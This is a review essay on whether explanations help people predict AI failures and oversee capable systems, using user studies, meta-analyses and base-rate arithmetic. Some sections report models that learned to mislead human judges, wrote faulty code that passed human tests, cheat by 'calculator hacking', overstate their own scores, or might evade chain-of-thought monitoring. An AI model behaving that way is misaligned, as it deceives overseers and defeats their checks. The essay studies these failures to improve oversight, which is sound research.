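*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations that help people predict what an AI will do also help them make decisions with it. Online workers saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time.

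The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four other meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Each person who saw explanations got one kind for half of the photographs and the other kind for the rest.

In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw both recommendations and explanations.

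| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI:** accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Making decisions:** accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation. When people made their own decisions, they overcame the AI's errors more often with similar meals than with ingredient lists (*p* = .01). People making decisions trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, which left them more likely to accept its mistakes, so trust also didn't show which explanation helped more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

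The researchers think the difference comes from effort. People asked to predict an AI have to study its explanations, but people making a decision can ignore them and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while making decisions. Their preferences resembled those of the people who had predicted the AI, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

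The prediction experiment may have been too weak to reveal a difference, though. Its participants could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would give the correct answer, which they could work out from the fat content on the screen, but they averaged 64%. They spent about seven minutes on the whole study, or less than 18 seconds per photograph. Many may have paid little attention to the explanations, in which case the tie is weak evidence that the two kinds are equally useful. The experiment also had no group that predicted the AI's answers without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped.

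Success at prediction may be necessary for better decisions, even if it doesn't guarantee them. Kruschel and colleagues call recognising where a model performs poorly a "prerequisite" for improving on its predictions. Baer and colleagues similarly describe theories of explanation in which people must understand a system before they can benefit in other ways. On this view, prediction tests can screen out explanations that are unlikely to help in a real job, but the ones that pass still need further testing.

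This reply is convincing for people who must act before they see an output, because they have to predict what the system will do. It is less convincing for error detection, because people can check an AI's path through a maze without being able to predict the AI's next path. An explanation that fails a prediction test could therefore still help people check finished answers.

### Crowdworkers, students and experts

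Online workers are easy to recruit in large numbers, but some pay little attention. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 17 of the 200 people in their first experiment because of how they answered questions such as "What colour is the sky?" Students may try harder and know more about machine learning, which makes them less like ordinary users. Both groups usually lack the knowledge that a doctor or fraud investigator has about the right answer, so an expert may foresee a failure that an online worker would miss.

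Some studies have used participants who were unlikely to be neutral. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that explains text classifiers through conversation. Six people took its simulation test. Four had co-written the paper, and the other two were students who had already tried the tool. Participants correctly predicted between 84% and 95% of outputs, depending on the kind of explanation. But they saw explanations of the same outputs they had to predict, and nobody took the test without explanations. The scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether the tool would help anyone else predict a model.

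Studies of experts have not clearly produced better results. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional fraud analysts judged real online purchases. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter did not improve their decisions compared with seeing the model's score alone. In another project, people without the relevant expertise did a simplified version of matching papers to reviewers. Most found the explanations helpful, but their decisions were worse. Highlighting similar passages in the two documents, without explaining the model, did improve their decisions.

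Evidence from medicine is mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but not always. Wrong recommendations substantially reduced clinicians' performance, and individual clinicians often could not tell them from right ones. More experienced clinicians tended to trust the AI less.

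A more favourable review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, counted 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no change. But many of the studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians had an AI's advice and heatmaps, so the advice could account for the whole gain.

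All of these expert studies measured decisions or trust, so they don't show whether a specialist could use an explanation to predict which cases a system will get wrong. The evidence on that still comes mostly from crowdworkers and students.

### What simulated users can and can't replace

Because experts' time is expensive, researchers have looked for cheaper ways to decide which explanations are worth testing. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed SimEvals, which replace the human participant with a machine learning model. Researchers train the model on the information a person would see, such as a record and its explanation, along with the right answer for each example, and then test it on new examples. A high score means the explanation contains information that helps with the task.

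In one test, a simulated user and human participants had to say whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. The simulated user learned from 16 examples and the people from 15, with 20 people in each condition.

| Explanation | Simulated user | People, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
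| Additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |

The simulation correctly identified LIME as the only helpful explanation. SHAP did badly because a positive score for a feature doesn't mean increasing the feature would raise the output. If a simulated user learns nothing from an explanation even with plenty of examples, researchers have good reason not to spend money testing it on people.

A high SimEvals score is much less informative about how people will perform. LIME gave the simulated user almost everything it needed, yet people got about three in ten answers wrong. Some learned to use the explanations and others didn't, which is why the interval is so wide. SimEvals can't show whether people will notice the useful information, understand it or trust it too much. For this reason, Chen and Talwalkar say simulations should not replace user studies.

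The paper's comparison with Hase and Bansal's experiment is weaker support. The paper's simulated user predicted outputs from explanations of those same outputs, whereas Hase and Bansal's forward test withheld those explanations. The human scores the paper cites also combine results from Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests. In the forward test alone, LIME's benefit was not clearly different from zero.

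*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* simulated users with explicit assumptions about how people learn and how much effort they can make. Before any tests with real people, the simulations correctly predicted which properties of explanations would help with which tasks. But the simulated users best matched the top-performing participants. Such a simulation may show what a capable, attentive person could do with an explanation, which is useful for design but too optimistic for estimating how many failures an ordinary user would foresee.

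### Few tests and the wrong outcomes

Most explanation methods may never have been tested on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 used terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested testing with people, and 128 of those had done it, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

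The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that described its user study only in the main text. The search also left out workshop papers and papers in other languages. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five included tests with users. They point out that multiplying their figure by ten would still give only 7%.

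Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't give the number of participants, and some used only two or three experts. Many only asked people whether an explanation was good, or compared it with an obviously worse one. Some untested method could therefore still work better than LIME, SHAP and heatmaps, which had disappointing results, but those results are no reason to assume that one does.

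Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, can detect effects that a single study would miss. Three recent ones measured different things. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared people who received AI advice with explanations to people who received the same kind of advice without them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies of trust.

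| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Combined result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Haag | Correct decisions, explained advice against unexplained | +0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Berger and colleagues, explanations without feedback | Performance against the better of person or AI alone | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Berger and colleagues, explanations with feedback | The same | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
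| Atf and Lewis | Trust | A "moderate positive correlation" |

Haag's comparison gives the best estimate of what explanations add to people's decisions, and the effect is very small, at 0.09 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 15 points, that would be a gain of about 1.4 points. A single study would need roughly 1,900 people per group to detect it. The estimate was 0.28 for studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 for those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. No type of explanation did significantly better than the others.

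None of these meta-analyses measured how well people predict failures. Haag excluded 15 reports because they asked people to predict a model's output. The overall figure for correct decisions doesn't show whether people caught more errors or just followed more good advice. Atf and Lewis's result on trust is even less direct evidence, since explanations can raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

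The negative result from Berger and colleagues doesn't mean that explanations did harm, because a team can do worse than the AI alone whenever people override good advice, with or without an explanation. More importantly, they found that only 10 of the 74 studies told people the right answer after each case. When people had explanations, results were 0.60 standard deviations (0 to 0.94) better in studies with this feedback than in studies without it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

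The data do not fully support that conclusion, because the true effect of explanations with feedback could still be zero or negative, and the combined estimate rests on only 24 of the 370 comparisons. No study in the collection randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most also reported only averages over a whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end.

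The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, so longer studies with feedback could still give explanations a fairer test. The experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues is a reason for caution. It varied both explanations and feedback, and explanations brought no improvement beyond that from feedback.

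## What would overseers of more capable systems need?

When a system outperforms its overseer, the overseer may not know the right answers and has to find a few failures among many successes. Training may also have made the system's explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. Researchers have evidence on each of these problems, but little of it comes from asking experts to predict failures with and without explanations.

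### When the overseer doesn't know the right answer

Someone who can predict a system's output but doesn't know the right answer can only compare the output with their own best answer. Suppose a system answers 95% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, while its overseer would get 70% right. The overseer can predict every output perfectly and raises an alarm whenever it differs from their own answer. If the two make mistakes independently, then:

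- the system is wrong and the overseer right on 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% of questions
- the system is right and the overseer wrong on 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of questions.

The overseer raises an alarm on 32% of the questions, and the system is wrong on only 11% of those. A better explanation of the system's outputs can't improve this, because the overseer already predicts them perfectly. The overseer flags 70% of the system's errors, which matches the overseer's own accuracy, and 30% of the system's correct answers, which matches the overseer's own error rate. If the overseer and the system tend to fail on the same questions, the overseer catches an even smaller share of the errors.

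Experts can't always supply the right answer either. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge. In 16 cases the official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

Overseers would avoid this problem if they knew what kinds of question a system gets wrong, as with the photograph of a crowd. This works only if the failures follow a pattern that people can recognise.

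### Errors on easy questions

Overseers of capable systems can't look for failures only on the hardest tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that strong models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants. They ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each.

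| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

People's sense of difficulty was a poor guide to these errors. The human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had some of their lowest scores on counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (ρ = −0.64).

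A correct answer to one question was also weak evidence that a model would answer the next one correctly. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 on the other three combined. People can become more confident in a model after seeing one right answer, as in the study by Vafa and colleagues, but that confidence would often be misplaced here.

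The one broad pattern was that 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. This pattern was more useful for predicting some models' failures than others'. Claude Fable 5.2 got full marks on 62% of the vision families and 83% of the reasoning and language families. GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on 90% and 89% respectively, so a warning about images would barely help its overseer.

About half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others. Even with a perfect account of how the model handles such a question, an overseer can't know whether the next try will fail, only how likely it is to fail.

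The test overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. This selection may also have strengthened the negative correlation with human difficulty. The human figures come from a larger set of questions, including some that the researchers later removed because people found them too hard.

### One failure in 200

Suppose a system fails on one task in 200. Its overseer catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other tasks. This overseer's sensitivity (*d′*) is about 2.5, compared with Ben's 1.56. The table shows the results over 20,000 tasks.

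| | System fails | System succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 995 | 1,075 |
| No alarm | 20 | 18,905 | 18,925 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,075 alarms are real, or about 7%. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*),

where *p* is the failure rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate.

The overseer judges about 94.9% of the tasks correctly, while someone who never raised an alarm would be right on about 99.5%. The overseer's alarms are still useful, because a task that triggers one is about 15 times as likely to fail as an average task. If checking an alarm always reveals whether it is real, the overseer has to check about 13 flagged tasks for each failure they catch. This is worthwhile if missing a failure is worse than doing 13 checks, as it might be for a surgical robot but not for a spelling checker.

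Catching more failures would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Even a hit rate of 100% would raise it only to 9%. To make half of the alarms real, the overseer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.4%. When failures are rare, an explanation therefore needs to show people when the system is safe to trust as well as when to be suspicious. An explanation that makes people more suspicious in general could make oversight unworkable, even if it helped them catch more errors in a balanced experiment.

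### When training rewards persuasion

Developers often train language models to produce answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training can reward a model for making wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

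The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged each answer within three minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students judged each program within ten minutes and could run their own tests.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. It also lowered the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people rejected (100% minus the paper's "false positive rate"). On the passage questions, the hit rate fell from 53.3% to 29.8% when the training signal came from general human preferences, and from 59.0% to 34.9% when it came from judgements of similar arguments. For programs, it fell by 18.3 percentage points.

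The change in the model's arguments probably caused most of the fall on the passage questions. The researchers compared hit rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had only two possible answers, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times, but with a different argument. After training, it invented or selectively quoted evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions.

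The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people wrote to check them. Developers may be vulnerable to the same problem at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat passed tests as a guarantee that an AI system's code is correct.

These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and people with more time might have caught more errors. However, one of the training signals came from judges who had no time limit, so careful judges don't necessarily prevent the problem. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted fault, but it did no better than chance at detecting the misleading answers.

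*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem that arises when the provider and the reader of an explanation have opposed interests. A bank that refuses someone a loan may prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use to challenge the decision. Methods such as LIME and SHAP can explain the same refusal differently, so the bank can choose the most convenient explanation. An outside examiner can at best check that it is consistent with the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that examiners would usually do better to test the system's decisions directly.

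Their argument concerns explanations computed for tables of personal data, but a company selling an AI system may have similar incentives. Training an AI system on people's approval can also favour convenient explanations, even if no one at the company chooses them.

Shared interests don't guarantee a useful explanation either. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, described a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Bordt's co-authors, about a version of SHAP that also scores combinations of features. This version recovers a model exactly only if it scores combinations as large as the largest ones the model uses. Thirty features have more than a billion possible combinations, far too many for anyone to read. Von Luxburg concluded that explanations come with useful guarantees mainly for models so simple that people hardly need them explained.

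### Can written reasoning remain informative?

The strongest case for explanations of capable systems concerns the reasoning a model writes while it works. If a model needs to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, its overseers can read them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Their co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

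*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers some support for this hope, having found that developers can train models to write more informative reasoning. The training helped both models whose reasoning had become less informative and models whose reasoning had not. The paper distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail:

- the reasoning leaves out information that would help predict the model's behaviour
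- the information is there, but people and other models can't easily understand it
- the information is clear, but whoever reads it still makes the wrong prediction.

The paper treats missing information as the most serious problem, because no reader can make up for it. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which may leave overseers less of it to read. Nobody yet knows how well the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

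Mayne and colleagues found that LLM simulators also benefited when given reasoning traces instead of self-explanations. But some of the self-explanations misled every simulator. Even at the lowest rate in the study, about 6%, misleading explanations would be more than ten times as common as failures in a system that fails once in 200 tasks. Reasoning can also leave out the real cause of a model's behaviour, as it did with the television shows in *Would this change your answer?*.

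### Predicting agents over long tasks

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Before the agent starts, its overseer has to predict what it might do over hours or days. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts from 12 of their collaborators, who worked on AI research, evaluation or policy.

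Each agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The original authors then graded the results. The forecasters knew how the agents worked but didn't know the research questions. Some questions had only 11 answers.

| What the forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| A median 30% chance that the authors would recommend acceptance, even weakly | The authors rejected both papers |
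| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | Both agents abandoned promising ideas after weak tests |
| 9 of 11 expected a loop of errors that the agent couldn't resolve | The agents resolved all but one technical problem |
| 7 of 11 expected selective reporting of results | The researchers found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results |
| 7 of 11 expected obvious formatting mistakes | Both papers exceeded the page limit |

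The forecasters correctly expected poor judgement but underestimated the agents' engineering. They may have relied on what they knew of earlier agents, which is a risk whenever someone learns a failure pattern from an older model. Two papers are too few to measure forecasting skill, and the authors knew that an AI had written the papers they graded. No forecaster received an explanation from the agent, so the study can't show whether one would have helped.

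Overseers could instead watch for early signs of trouble, but these may be hard to see. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 agent runs. Agents rarely caught their first mistake, and the run often continued and kept looking correct. Some runs that counted as successes had deleted data or corrupted systems. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty early in a research task poorly predicted whether it would fail. In successful runs, confidence at the last step was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run, while in failed runs it was 6 points lower. By the last step, the overseer can reject the result but can't prevent anything the agent has already done.

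People also miss errors in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent on six programming tasks. In two of these, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The order of the tasks may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. If this effect is real, it could make hidden defects harder to catch for overseers of reliable systems, who will usually have seen many successes since the last failure. But the second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects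 before and after a visible failure.

Better displays of an agent's work may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked them to screenshots of its work. Twelve people used it to judge some answers and a standard display to judge others. They were 77% accurate with the new interface and 73% accurate with the standard one.

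The reported figures imply that this difference came entirely from fewer false alarms, since people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. With the new interface, they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). They also identified wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, which would be useful to an overseer with many results to check. The study had so few people that even the difference in confidence is uncertain.

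### Help from other models

If a system is too capable or too fast for people to oversee alone, another model could help them. But several advisers may share the same mistaken beliefs. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 experts to predict from screenshots which of two web page designs had done better in a real trial. They were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote was no better. Their answers had a correlation of 0.54. By the same correction that applies to repeated answers from one person, the 15 experts were worth 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8 independent opinions. A panel of 16 votes from language models was worth about two. The task had nothing to do with AI failures, but the same calculation applies to any group of overseers. Ten models with similar training might all miss the same failure, and their agreement would make the system look safe.

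AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer rejected their papers in every round of revision. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. A fair test would need some good papers. The reviewer also listed serious flaws among many minor ones, so an overseer would have to work out which mattered.

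Models are also imperfect judges of their own work. *OWE-Bench* (2026) had models read the logs of their own long engineering runs and forecast their scores on hidden tests. Every model overestimated its scores on average, by 13 to 40 points. In *rTaste* (2026), agents forecast the outcomes of experiments they had designed. Although they had read more while designing the experiments, they did not do measurably better than an outside model that saw only a research paper and the written plans.

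Forecasting failures from training data is even harder. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested whether models could predict what harmful behaviour training data would produce, and found that leading models are "not naturally good" at it. Tools that read a model's internals have had some success with planted faults, but they have not improved other models' predictions of naturally occurring behaviour.

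A more promising use of models is to test a new system on realistic tasks before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with earlier models and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the rates of misbehaviour in real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

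Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts of the rates were no better on average than assuming the rates would match the previous model's. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", when the actual rate was 35.2. At the actual rate, if an overseer caught 80% of cases and raised false alarms on 5% of other replies, only about one in 180 alarms would be a real case.

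This method forecasts how often a model will fail, not which replies will be wrong. An overseer could use the forecast to decide whether to release a system or how much checking to pay for, but would need more information to choose which replies to check.

### A test with experts and real failures

A more decisive experiment would ask experts to predict the failures of a system they might oversee. Suppose a bank plans to use an agent to repair faults in its software. Before the agent starts each repair, experienced engineers state the probability that it will fail. Researchers record these forecasts before deployment and later audit the repairs thoroughly to determine which ones failed.

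The researchers assign the engineers at random to three groups:

- **No explanation:** they see a description of the agent and its overall failure rate.
- **Past behaviour:** they also see a searchable record of thousands of earlier repairs and whether each one failed.
- **Past behaviour and explanations:** they see the same record, with the agent's explanation of each repair.

All three groups have the same amount of time and make forecasts about the same new repairs. Comparing the first two groups shows how much past behaviour helps, and comparing the last two shows what explanations add. Some of the repairs should be done under changed conditions, such as in an unfamiliar programming language, because an overseer needs to know when old experience no longer applies.

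The researchers can score the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability of failure and *o* is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the agent succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes the probability of failure is *q* but states *p*, their expected score is

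*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

This is lowest when *p* = *q*. Wen and colleagues paid people to judge programs, but their payments did not have this property. People earned $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one and $2 for saying they were unsure. Someone who had no idea could expect $5 by claiming certainty, so the researchers warned readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

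Brier scores should be compared with a baseline when failures are rare. If the agent fails on one repair in 200, someone who always forecasts a 0.5% chance of failure scores 0.0050. The overseer with the 80% hit rate would score 0.0508, about ten times worse, if they treated every alarm as a certain failure and every other repair as a certain success. If they forecast a 7.4% chance of failure after an alarm and 0.1% otherwise, they would score 0.0047, about 5% better than the baseline. Researchers should therefore report the improvement over the baseline, along with the hit and false-alarm rates at a chosen cut-off.

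Existing studies have tried every part of this test, but not together.

| Part of the test | Who has tried it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts recorded in advance | Kirgis and colleagues | Only two research projects |
| Natural failure rates | Williams and colleagues | No human forecasters |
| A group without explanations | Colin and colleagues, among others | Experts and rare failures |
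| A group given only past behaviour | Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Experts and a recent model |
| Expert participants | Kirgis and colleagues | Explanations to compare |
| Probabilities with a proper score | *rTaste* | Human forecasters |
| Shifted inputs | Colin and colleagues, with huskies and wolves | A realistic, highly capable system |

The main obstacle is the size of the study required. To estimate a hit rate of 80% to within ten points, a study needs about 60 failures. If one repair in 200 fails, that means roughly 12,000 repairs. Even with only one forecast per repair in each group, each group would need 60 engineers making 200 forecasts each. Repeated forecasts by the same person are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

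Researchers could save money by including more failures than would occur naturally and adjusting the results afterwards, but people may behave differently when failures are common. They could also ask engineers to forecast the failure rate for each type of repair. This would need far fewer forecasts and would still help the bank decide which repairs to give to the agent, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could predict which individual repairs would fail.
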